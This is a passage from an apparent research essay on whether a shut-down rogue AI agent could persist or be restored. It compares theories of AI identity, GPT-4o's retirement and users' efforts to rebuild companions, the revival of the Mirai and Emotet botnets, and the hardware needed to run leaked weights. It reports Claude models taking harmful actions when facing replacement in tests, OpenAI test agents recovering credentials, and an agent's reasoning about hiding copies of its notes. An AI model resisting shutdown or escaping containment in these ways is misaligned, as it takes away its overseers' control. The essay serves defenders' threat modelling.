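Chalmers, who ties the individual to a conversation's memory thread, took up the question partly because he received hundreds of emails from people who believed a new being had emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. *On and Contra Chalmers*, a review of his paper, quotes his definition of a thread as a chain of instances in which each successor receives the previous instance's conversation history as its context. The model can change from one instance to the next.

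On Chalmers's definition, an agent rebuilt from weights alone starts a new thread because it receives no history, while loading the old conversation into another model would continue the old thread. Zhao and Zhao's position is similar, but it relies on saved memory instead of the conversation. Taken literally, Chalmers's definition would end a thread at every Enoch migration, because the new copy starts with a fresh session. The imagined agent, which also starts from a few files, would be a series of short-lived individuals. But Chalmers describes succession as roughly a memory relation, so he might accept saved notes as a link.

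The review, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), doubts that a thread is a single continuing thing. It expects that software could alternate between two companies' models from one token to the next and still produce a coherent reply. In that case, it is hard to identify a single thing that continues, and a thread may last only one token.

Jonathan Birch doubts that even the full conversation is enough. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, an essay that disputes his view, quotes his comparison with a patient who sees a different doctor at each visit. Detailed notes help the new doctor but don't turn the new doctor into the old one. The essay replies that the comparison leaves out the weights. A model with the same weights and the same text is more like a doctor whose brain has been reset to its earlier state and who then relives the same history. This reply applies to an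 agent restored on its old weights, but much less to Enoch, because Claude reading GPT's notes looks very much like a new doctor with the old doctor's file.

The weights matter most in the "model-persona" view, which Beckmann and Butlin take seriously. In this view, the individual is the machinery inside a model that produces a given persona. Their example is a user who grows attached to a chatbot character called Aura, loses the account, and then talks the same model back into the same character. Beckmann and Butlin find it natural to think that the user has partly recovered Aura, even without any memories or files. The model-persona view can explain this because the machinery that produces Aura was still in the model after the account was lost.

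They support this with research on the internal activity of three open models playing 275 roles. In one model, four directions of variation accounted for 70% of the differences between roles, which suggests that a model has a limited repertoire of characters. But the view also depends on those characters having real boundaries, and Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for that incomplete. They distinguish deep personas from shallow roles, such as a helpful assistant pretending to be Darwin. The imagined agent's persona file might produce only a shallow role. The agent's underlying persona would then be the model's ordinary assistant, which is active wherever people run that model, and the destroyed agent would have survived only in the sense that every other user's assistant had.

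Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, doubts that there is one right answer. *The Pando Problem* (2025) is named after a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens that share a root system. Either each tree or the whole grove can count as one individual, and Kulveit thinks AI systems allow at least as many choices. If the individual is one conversation, the imagined agent is gone. If it is the model, shutting down a server did not destroy it. If it is the character, the agent could return on other weights, since Kulveit expects that a different model could take on the character fairly faithfully with enough training data.

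Derek Parfit wrote about people, so applying his view to software takes some extrapolation. *The Unimportance of Identity* (Parfit, 1995) imagines a machine that records a traveler's body on Earth while destroying it. The person who wakes up on Mars seems to remember the traveler's whole life. Some people call this a fast way to travel, and others think the traveler has died and left a replica. Parfit distinguishes being exactly alike from being one and the same thing, since two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. He thought that what matters is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, and that it comes in degrees.

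A complete backup running on the old weights resembles the traveler on Mars. The weights alone are more like a recording made before the traveler's life had really begun. An agent built from them would share the old one's abilities and perhaps its temperament, but none of its memories or plans, so it would be only weakly connected to the old agent. If two copies of the backup ran at once, both would be strongly connected to the original. A New Statesman article on Parfit describes his similar case of a divided brain, in which each half goes into a new body. Parfit thought it would be arbitrary to call one of the two people the real original. Zhao and Zhao's rule about authority does select one copy, but for practical reasons that Parfit's argument doesn't address.

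| Account | Old weights, no saved state | Saved state on a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Zhao | A new agent | The same agent, if the move is authorized |
| Chalmers | A new thread | The same thread, if the conversation carries over |
| Model-persona view | The same individual, if the same persona returns | A different individual |
| Kulveit | Depends on whether one counts conversations, models or characters | Also depends |
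| Parfit | Weakly connected to the old agent | More strongly connected, if the character carries over |

### What this changes for a defender

Somebody trying to contain the imagined agent can take most of the necessary steps without choosing among these accounts, because none of them affects whether the email token still works, who holds the wallet's key or whether an accomplice has a backup. Kulveit suggests checking whether a safety conclusion still holds under a different assumption about what the individual is. Cancelling the token makes sense under any of these accounts, but the decision to stop watching because the agent is dead depends on which one is right.

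Defenders who settle too early on one account of what the agent is could miss it. If they identify it with its weights, they might watch for one particular model while the old agent runs on another. They might also identify it with its files and relax after deleting the last backup, although OpenAI's test agents resumed their old habits with an empty message board.

The agent's own idea of what it is might also affect what it tries to save. Kulveit asked ChatGPT 4.5 to write stories from its own perspective. In one, an assistant tells a user that stealing its weights is unnecessary because "my real self exists in our conversations". This is weak evidence of what an agent would do, since Kulveit had asked for fiction and the model had been reading about AI identity. But an agent that reasoned this way would try to hide copies of its notes rather than its weights.

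## GPT-4o's users kept the conversations but lost the weights

Users of GPT-4o, a chat model OpenAI released in May 2024, have in a way tested the idea in Kulveit's story that an AI's real self is in its conversations. Some had given the model a name and a personality and talked to it for months as a friend or partner. After OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT, they still had their chat logs, saved memories and descriptions of the companion's character, but they could no longer use the model. They had never had its weights, so they could either press OpenAI to bring it back or rebuild the companion on another model.

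### From removal to retirement

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company brought the model back for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, and OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in two weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the number of these users at about 100,000.

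Existing conversations stayed in users' accounts and switched to newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A user could open an old chat and continue with the same history but different weights. Developers kept access longer through the API, the paid service that lets outside programs send text to OpenAI's models. The table combines OpenAI's notices with dates from Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), 量子位's Chinese news report on the campaign to save the model, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

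| Date | What OpenAI did or planned |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days |
| September 27, 2025 | Confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen |
| February 13, 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| February 17, 2026 | Removed the version called chatgpt-4o-latest from the API |
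| April 3, 2026 | Ended the last access for business and education customers, through customized chatbots |
| October 23, 2026 | Planned end of the oldest API version, from May 2024 |
| January 14, 2027 | Planned end of GPT-4o in the API |

The name GPT-4o covered several checkpoints. In March 2025, OpenAI told developers that chatgpt-4o-latest was the version running in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed that version from the API four days after the retirement and had not published a fixed copy of it when Wu wrote in August 2026. The newest fixed version dated from November 2024. Somebody who used the API in March 2026 to look for a companion from the previous summer would therefore have found an older version of the model they remembered.

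Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were setting up their own versions of GPT-4o at home through the API, using the original to train them. This setup can move the memory and the harness to the user's computer, but GPT-4o's weights stay on OpenAI's servers. If the user trains a second model on GPT-4o's replies, that model is an imitation with its own weights.

### What the protesters said

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the 1,482 English-language posts tagged #keep4o on X between August 6 and 14, 2025, which came from 381 accounts. Two people read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, about 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, such as having built a business around the model, and about 6% expressed both.

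These shares depend heavily on how Lai grouped the themes. Only 55 of the 192 posts in the practical group mentioned productivity or handing over tasks. Coders put most of the others there because the writer felt respected, validated or understood, which sounds more like attachment. The 27% attachment share also leaves out the most common theme, treating the model as more than a tool, which appeared in 33% of posts. Adding it would raise the share to over a third. So attachment was probably a larger part of the protest than these shares suggest, and work a smaller part. But the ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the tag.

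Few of the posts describe moving a companion to another service. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote of a companion. Lai attributes this to users seeing the companion as inseparable from the model and from OpenAI's service, so that moving it made no sense to them and protest was their only option. Timing may be a simpler explanation for some of the shortage of such posts. OpenAI removed the model and restored it within those nine days, so users had little time to rebuild a companion elsewhere and soon had no need to.

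Wu's study covers the same tag over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. Only 2.3% of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% argued that nothing else was equivalent. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and has so far checked only the reasons against a human reader's judgments, on a sample of 200 posts, so the 2.3% figure remains unchecked. The sample is also likely to miss people who have already moved on, because people use the tag to ask OpenAI to keep the model.

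### Rebuilding a companion elsewhere

People behave differently when they know a service is closing for good. The AI companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, and Jaime Banks asked 58 of its users about the loss for *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Most described it as a death, either literally or as a metaphor. Most also saved their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform, so at least some who described the loss as a death also prepared to bring the companion back. Many planned for the closure with their companion.

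According to Lai's summary of the study, users who thought of the companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to the app grieved for it as irrecoverably dead.

A larger disruption followed in China in July 2026, when new rules on humanlike AI services took effect. On July 15, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen dropped their companion features. Sixth Tone reports that Qwen did so at once, while Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 89 posts about the withdrawals on RedNote, a Chinese social network, along with some 3,400 comments and replies. Before the deadline, users had exported chat histories, copied character descriptions and prompts, and asked companions to summarize their personalities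 and shared memories.

One user found that conversation flowed naturally on the new platform and that their companion still knew details from before. Another found that their companion no longer seemed aware of their shared past and referred to events that had never happened. Some users concluded that their companion had come back, while others concluded that they were talking to a copy or a stranger.

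The harness caused part of the trouble. Some platforms stored the imported history but didn't retrieve the relevant parts during a conversation, so the model answered without them. Others couldn't send messages unprompted, as the old companion had done. The model mattered too, because the same prompt could produce an unfamiliar manner with different weights. One user described the character as the anchor, the model as its foundation and the shared memories as its substance. This user felt that the companion had returned once all three were rebuilt in a new setting.

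Users can lose a companion when the model's behavior changes, even if the companion stays where it is. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed its erotic roleplay features. Users kept the app and their accounts, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that they called their companions "cold" and "lobotomized". *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) describes similar reactions to the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in a Reddit community for people with AI partners, where many members no longer recognized their companions.

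None of these studies measured how closely a rebuilt companion resembled the original. They report the judgments of users who knew they had switched, which may have affected what they noticed. *My Boyfriend is AI* also found users who complained that their companion's personality drifted while the model version stayed the same. They may have been right, since a provider can change instructions or safety systems without renaming the model, but they may also have imagined some of the drift.

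A fairer test would give GPT-4o and a newer model the same persona text and history, then ask users to pick out their companion without telling them which model was which. A third condition, GPT-4o without the history, would help separate the effect of the weights from that of the saved state. Outsiders can run such a test only while the API still offers GPT-4o, which is until January 14 if Digital Matters has the date right. The version that most closely matched the one in ChatGPT is already unavailable to them.

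### People who would bring an agent back

An accomplice with a backup can restore the imagined agent, perhaps for money or because of a shared aim. The behavior of GPT-4o's users suggests that people will also work without pay to bring back an AI they value. They wrote petitions, learned to use the API and kept campaigning for months after the model was retired. In China, Yuan and colleagues found people who shared export tools and tutorials with strangers, and one who helped somebody else sort and preserve a conversation history. Some kept their original account in case the companion came back.

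Most of this took little effort, and posting under a tag is much easier than running a server. The users were also trying to save something they considered harmless, and many might refuse to revive an agent that had stolen money or broken into computers. However, restoring an agent takes only one person with the right files. If one in a thousand users of a popular agent cared enough to keep a copy of its folder, far more people would have copies than a restoration requires. The person who restored it wouldn't have to share the agent's aims, and might not believe the reports of what it had done.

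Sympathizers can also pressure whoever holds the weights. In August 2025, OpenAI gave in to such pressure and restored GPT-4o, though the sympathizers had only their own records of it. Their second campaign, which now asks for something more lasting, has not succeeded. Wu counted 976 posts that called for long-term preservation or independent use, including the release of the weights. On October 7, 2026, a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights without its training data or methods. 量子位 reports that the supporter compared this to asking for a finished dish and not the recipe. If OpenAI published the weights, it could never retire the model again.

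Some people share their saved companions with others. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes users with intense attachments to chatbot personas that often talked about spirals and awakening. These users saved and posted texts, known as seeds and spores, that were meant to call up a persona in a new chat, for another person or on another company's model. Lopez compares the personas to parasites because they spread through their users' efforts. The essay nevertheless opens with an offer to archive personas submitted by readers who have an unhealthy relationship with an AI but still care about its persona, and perhaps, with funding, to run them together in a community.

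A comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* attributes the users' efforts partly to altruism and partly to a sense of self-importance that the chatbot had encouraged.

The evidence comes from what such users chose to make public. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (nyxwrites, 2026) praises Lopez's fieldwork, a search through about a year of public material, but disputes two of the essay's claims. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* also relies on a search, in its case of hundreds of Reddit accounts. Such searches can show that people post revival texts, but not how common the texts are or whether a person or a chatbot thought of posting them. *Persona Parasitology* calls the discussion so far fairly descriptive and warns that the comparison with parasites fails in important ways.

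It is also unclear whether the texts revive anything. A model given a page of mystical language will often reply in the same style, so a reader may mistake imitation of the prompt for a returning persona. One test would be to compare replies to these texts in fresh chats with replies, in separate chats, to texts in the same style that describe no particular persona. The controlled tests on Paul and Ada give some reason to expect that a detailed text would bring back a recognizable manner, but their texts were much more systematic, and each was given to the model it had been written for.

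### What stored weights preserve

Users who want their old companion back are right that the weights hold a personality they cannot easily get elsewhere. An OpenAI developer explained that a model's personality shifts with every training run because of random factors, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. OpenAI could therefore repeat GPT-4o's training and still get a model with a different personality. If so, a company that deletes the last copy of a checkpoint cannot recover its personality from the training data and code.

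According to *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026), companies rarely delete a model completely when they retire it. In 2025, Anthropic promised not to delete the models it has released or those with significant internal use, with no exception for a model that has caused harm. The company also interviews each model before retiring it and keeps the transcript with a report on how people used the model. It does not promise to act on the preferences a model expresses.

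One of Anthropic's reasons is safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic hopes that retiring models more gently will make this less likely. The company also acknowledges that users who value a particular model lose something when it is retired, and raises the more speculative possibility that the models have welfare of their own.

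Anthropic's promise covers storing the weights but not keeping the models available. Anthropic reports that the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in proportion to their number, while storing the weights is cheap. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes one exception, a model that Anthropic retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users, partly because many people found its character compelling. The company has not committed to doing the same for every model. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised the original commitment as going beyond anything at other labs, but wanted practical ways to keep using old models.

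With the weights in storage, Anthropic could run a retired model again years later if it also kept software that can run them. That would bring back the model's skills and default manner, but not any user's companion. Restoring a GPT-4o companion would require the right checkpoint, its conversations, its persona text and the memory system that chose which old messages the model saw. Users have many of the records and OpenAI has the rest, so neither could fully restore the companion alone.

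The owner of Paul, the agent from the persona tests, will soon be in the same position. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic will retire Paul's model, Claude Opus 4.5, from its own API on January 22, 2027. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of their services that offer Claude models, so Paul's owner may have a little longer there. After that, even an owner with the complete persona file and every transcript will have to move Paul to another model or persuade Anthropic to run the old one.

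## The Mirai and Emotet botnets after their takedowns

GPT-4o's users kept their records but could not get the weights. In several well-documented computer crime cases, the reverse happened: a criminal operation ended while its software stayed in circulation. The best known case is the Mirai botnet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* defines a botnet as a collection of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls as a group without the owners' knowledge or permission. The operator sends orders from one or more control servers. Mirai's operators mostly ordered distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working.

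A botnet's code corresponds loosely to the imagined agent's weights and harness, and the infected devices to its computers. Control of the botnet's servers is a form of access, like the agent's credentials. Apart from a list of its victims, a botnet has little that resembles the agent's memory.

### Strangers were using Mirai's code within weeks

Mirai began to spread on August 1, 2016. It searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had their factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in 20 hours. In September it knocked out the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime. On September 30, someone using the name Anna-senpai posted the source code on a hacking forum.

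Krebs on Security (2016) quoted the post releasing Mirai's source code, in which Anna-senpai wrote that the botnet usually reached 380,000 devices but had shrunk to about 300,000 because internet providers were cleaning up. Krebs doubted that the release was generous. He explained that criminals often publish their code when investigators get close, so that the police won't find that they are the only people who have it.

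Anna-senpai was Paras Jha, a 20-year-old student. Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman pleaded guilty in December 2017 to creating and operating the botnet. By then other people had been using the code for more than a year. Level 3, a telecommunications company, had counted 213,000 infected devices before the code was released. *Hacked DVRs Surge To 400,000* (Karas, 2016) reported that the count was 493,000 about two weeks after the release, and that Level 3 attributed the increase to "multiple new Mirai botnets".

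That count may overstate the growth. Antonakakis and colleagues warn that a device whose internet address changes can appear several times in a count of addresses, so they counted only devices searching for victims at the start of each hour. Their total fluctuated between 200,000 and 300,000, apart from a brief peak of 600,000 in late November, and fell to about 100,000 by February 2017. The new botnets may therefore have been competing for many of the same devices. Mirai removes rival infections from a device, including other versions of Mirai.

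The researchers also found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. Infected devices regularly look up the address of their control server, so the researchers roughly estimated each group's size from the number of lookups at one large American internet provider. The original group had the most lookups in late September and early October, but newer groups had overtaken it by the middle of October. One of them attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, on October 21, and many people could not reach Netflix, Reddit or Twitter.

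Some groups shared targets, so there were probably fewer than 33 operators, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. But at least one operator, the British hacker Daniel Kaye, had no connection to the original botnet. He confessed that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack a competitor. Kaye's version of Mirai had a new way of getting into home routers, and in November 2016 a fault in it knocked about 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline.

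The evidence suggests that these were new botnets rather than a return of the first one. Their operators had Jha's code, but they set up their own control servers and infected their own devices. Lacking the old botnet's devices was only a small disadvantage, because a Mirai infection disappears when the owner restarts the device, and Krebs reported that a restarted device could be infected again within minutes unless somebody changed its password. Even the original botnet had to keep reinfecting devices to maintain its size. In the terms used for agents, the new botnets were re-creations, and the largest were about as large as the original. The group that attacked Dyn had 61,440 lookups on its busiest day, compared with 58,335 for Jha's.

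Two of Mirai's creators, Jha and Norman, also still had the skills to build another botnet after giving up the first. Between December 2016 and February 2017, they infected more than 100,000 devices to create a separate botnet for advertising fraud.

### Mirai's descendants in 2025 and 2026

Programmers have been modifying Mirai's code ever since. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues monitored two of its most popular descendants, Hajime and Mozi, for more than eight months and concluded that no single botnet could represent the type any longer (*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, 2023). *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) compares four others. They spread much as Mirai did, but different people control them, and they attack different devices through different weaknesses. American authorities disrupted one of the four, Moobot, in 2024 with a court's permission, but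 it was still active in August 2026, according to Censys' *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (2026). The same month, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) reported a newly observed botnet built on the Mirai framework.

Mirai's largest descendants are bigger than Mirai ever was. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) estimated that one of them, Aisuru, had infected one to four million machines. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru and three other botnets, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had hijacked more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The Hacker News' *Global DDoS Attacks* (2026)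 identifies all four as variants of Mirai.

Only 9% of Aisuru's known control servers were still active after the operation. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026) found that within four months, the number of known servers had more than doubled from its level before the takedown. The data come from a public database that anyone in the security community can submit to, so some of the increase may reflect more reporting. Kimwolf did not recover. Nokia (2026), which helped with the takedown, considers it inactive but reports that it broke up into more than 20 competing botnets. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of running Kimwolf, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

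It is harder to tell whether the March takedown reduced attacks. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from DDoS attacks, blocked 251 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the third quarter, down from 805 in the second, and suggests that the takedown may be the reason (Cloudflare, 2026). But the second quarter came right after the takedown, and its total was more than six times the first quarter's, according to an earlier Cloudflare report (2026). If the takedown caused the later fall, it took months to have an effect.

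Mirai-type traffic peaked in August 2026, when Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of it. Cloudflare describes this as 46.5% of the traffic it blocked at the network level that quarter, but the quarter's total was 273 petabytes, so August's Mirai traffic was about 21% of it. The 46.5% may refer to all three months. Either share is large for ten-year-old code. A year earlier, Mirai accounted for almost 2% of network-level attacks, according to IDM's *DDoS attack surge threatens critical infrastructure*, but that figure counts attacks, not traffic volume, so it does not show how fast Mirai has grown.

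Censys attributes the botnets' persistence mainly to a steady supply of insecure devices. Nokia's *DDoS in 2025* reports that after an earlier American takedown, in August 2025, other botnets took over the freed devices within days. The public code saves newcomers the work of writing a botnet, but would be of little use if owners and manufacturers had secured the devices.

### Emotet came back through a partner

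Emotet spread through spam email. Its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals, who installed their own malware, including ransomware. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its infrastructure, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They redirected the infected computers to police servers, according to The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, ‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’*. On April 25, German police used the captured infrastructure to send those computers a module that uninstalled Emotet, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021).

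Some Emotet emails still went out in the weeks after the seizure, but Duncan (2021) explains in *Emotet Returns* that these came from remnants of the old system. Duncan and colleagues then saw nothing new until November 15, almost ten months after the takedown.

This time the infections came from TrickBot, another botnet. Emotet had once installed TrickBot on the computers it infected, and now TrickBot was installing Emotet. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes this as helping the Emotet gang recover. TrickBot had itself survived an attempted takedown (SiliconANGLE, 2021). According to researchers at the security firm AdvIntel, cited in Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken*, the Conti ransomware gang, another former Emotet customer, also strongly influenced the return.

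According to Cisco Talos, TrickBot's servers sent infected computers a command to download a new version of Emotet. Whoever brought Emotet back must therefore have had more than an old copy of the program, probably the source code and somebody who understood it. The police had arrested two people, and the simplest explanation is that other members of the gang were still free. The gang may also have passed the code to a partner.

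The gang had to replace Emotet's servers and infected computers. Emotet had run on several hundred servers before the takedown, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021). In November, NetSec.news reported that at least 246 infected devices were acting as control servers and that the gang was probably rebuilding everything from scratch. The similarity between these numbers does not show that Emotet had regained its reach, because a control server can manage many infected computers or very few. NetSec.news thought that the number of infected devices was still low, and Cisco Talos found less spam than when Emotet was at full strength. A fair comparison would need counts of infected computers made in the same way before and after the takedown.

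| Part | First Mirai botnet | Emotet |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Jha published it | Somebody still had it and could update it |
| Operators | Moved on, then pleaded guilty | Police arrested two; others probably continued |
| Control servers | New operators set up their own | Police seized them; the gang built new ones |
| Infected devices | New operators infected devices again | Police removed the malware; TrickBot supplied new victims |
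| Outside help | Not needed | TrickBot and, according to AdvIntel, Conti |
| What followed | Unrelated botnets within weeks | The same malware, almost ten months later |

Emotet's return was closer to a restoration than any of the Mirai copies, because the code, the partners and probably some of the people were the same. But Emotet had lost the access it had built up over years, and TrickBot had to give it new access. An agent that came back with its memory and an accomplice but none of its passwords would be in a similar position.

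The difference in speed probably has several causes. Only people with Emotet's code could revive it, while anyone on the forum could download Mirai's. Emotet's business also depended on infrastructure and customers that took longer to replace, and the arrests may have made its remaining members cautious. The publication of Mirai's code better explains why there were dozens of Mirai botnets but only one Emotet.

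### How far malware code resembles model weights

A stranger can run published malware or leaked weights without the maker's permission, and neither the maker nor the police can recall the copies. Jha could not have withdrawn Mirai when he pleaded guilty. But Mirai was much easier to run than a large model. It ran on other people's cameras, most of which sent probes at under 250 bytes per second, while a large model needs expensive hardware.

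A copy of the imagined agent's weights is also a much less complete record of that agent than Mirai's source code was of Mirai. Mirai's code specifies how the program spreads, which attacks it can carry out and which server controls it, so a newcomer who substituted their own server had a working botnet that behaved like Jha's. The agent's weights specify none of these things without a harness and instructions.

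The police could uninstall Emotet from computers around the world because those computers received commands from servers that the police had taken over. Downloaded weights have no built-in control channel, so seizing the developer's computers would not let the police delete other people's copies.

However, a capable model can do things that malware cannot. Mirai's code could not find a new way into routers, so Kaye had to provide one. Infections by that route fell when Deutsche Telekom patched its routers, and the program could not find another. But OpenAI's test agents found new flaws and credentials after the company rebuilt its package store. A model could also write much of a new harness, or help its owner write one.

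This ability has limits, because somebody still has to start the model in a first harness, and the model cannot recover the imagined agent's correspondence or wallet key. Human programmers have also been adapting malware for ten years, which is how Mirai's descendants got past defenses that would have stopped the original. A capable model might do the same work faster, for people who cannot program. If so, fixing one weakness at a time would protect potential victims for a shorter period than it did against Mirai.

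The botnets support the claim that once copies are public, shutting down one operation does not stop other people from starting similar ones. Those people don't need the first operator's servers, victims or secrets. This applies to weights too, because it depends only on whether others have copies, want to use them and can find something to attack. The defender can't do anything about the copies, but Deutsche Telekom's patch shows that removing the targets can work. The botnets do not support the broader claim that destroyed software always comes back. Emotet disappeared for months, Kimwolf was inactive three months after its takedown, and nobody is known to have rebuilt Jha's original network.

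The newcomers also did not need to share the first operator's aims. Jha and his partners had run a company that sold protection against DDoS attacks, some of which they launched themselves. The newcomers used the code against a Liberian telephone company, an Italian politician's website and a Russian cooking blog. Most strangers who downloaded the imagined agent's weights would likewise have their own plans, and would probably never have heard of the agent.

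## What a stranger with leaked weights would still need

People who copied Mirai's code could run it on other people's cameras, but those who downloaded Meta's LLaMA language models in March 2023 needed a fairly powerful computer of their own. Meta had announced the models in February and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On March 3, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the files spread quickly through torrents, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another.

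*Runaway LLaMA* reports that the link led to all four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. By the next day, one downloader had the smallest model running in about 22 GB of graphics memory, according to a post quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact*. At two bytes per parameter, that model's weights fill about 14 GB, and the program and its working data presumably took up the rest. The largest model's weights would fill 130 GB, too much for a processor with 80 GB of memory.

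Meta had decided not to launch LLaMA as a public chatbot, so people who downloaded the leaked weights had to supply the program that ran the model, its instructions and, if they wanted an agent, a harness with tools and memory. The leak shows how fast a developer can lose control of its weights, but it offers little evidence about restoring an agent because nobody was trying to restore one.

### What the strongest downloadable models can do

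People can now download far more capable models, often with the developer's permission. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far such models trail by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the real gap is longer.

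Open models look weaker on newer tests. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index so that 60% of it depends on private tests or hidden answers. The gap between the best proprietary model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 now scores 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46.

In December 2025, open models were four months behind closed ones on a general index but up to eight months behind on METR's measure of how long a task a model can finish. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggested that month that developers may be tuning their models to public tests, or that open models may struggle more with long tasks. The second possibility would matter a good deal to someone who wanted to leave an agent running unattended.

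Kimi K3.1 Pro is nevertheless a strong agent. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. In a ranking based on more than 17,500 real user sessions, K3.1 Pro came first among open models and thirteenth overall.

Some of these skills would help a stranger set up the model itself. According to Kimi's technical blog, an early version of Kimi K3, the previous model, did most of its developers' work on speeding up code for graphics processors. Running a huge model on whatever processors a stranger can get requires much the same work.

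### How much hardware the weights need

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 GB of memory for the weights alone. A common type of server has eight processors with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in all, so the model needs at least two. In general, the number of servers is

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{N\,b}{640}\right\rceil,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $b$ is the number of bytes per parameter, and the brackets mean rounding up.

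Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, fits the example. It has one trillion parameters, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Mistral released the weights in October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The table compares it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page.

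| Bytes per parameter | Mistral Large 4 | Servers | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 4 | 5,600 GB | 9 |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 2 | 2,800 GB | 5 |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | 1 | 1,400 GB | 3 |

Storing each weight in fewer bytes reduces the hardware needed to run the model, but it rounds the weights, which can change the model's output slightly. This hardly matters to someone who just wants a useful assistant, but someone trying to restore a particular agent would be running a slightly different model from the one the agent used.

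Both models use only a small part of their weights for each word. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion of its parameters at a time. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next word may use a different part. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) makes the same point about Kimi K3, whose developer recommends at least 64 processors. The article puts their price at about 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million at seven yuan to the dollar) and their power use at nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home can supply.

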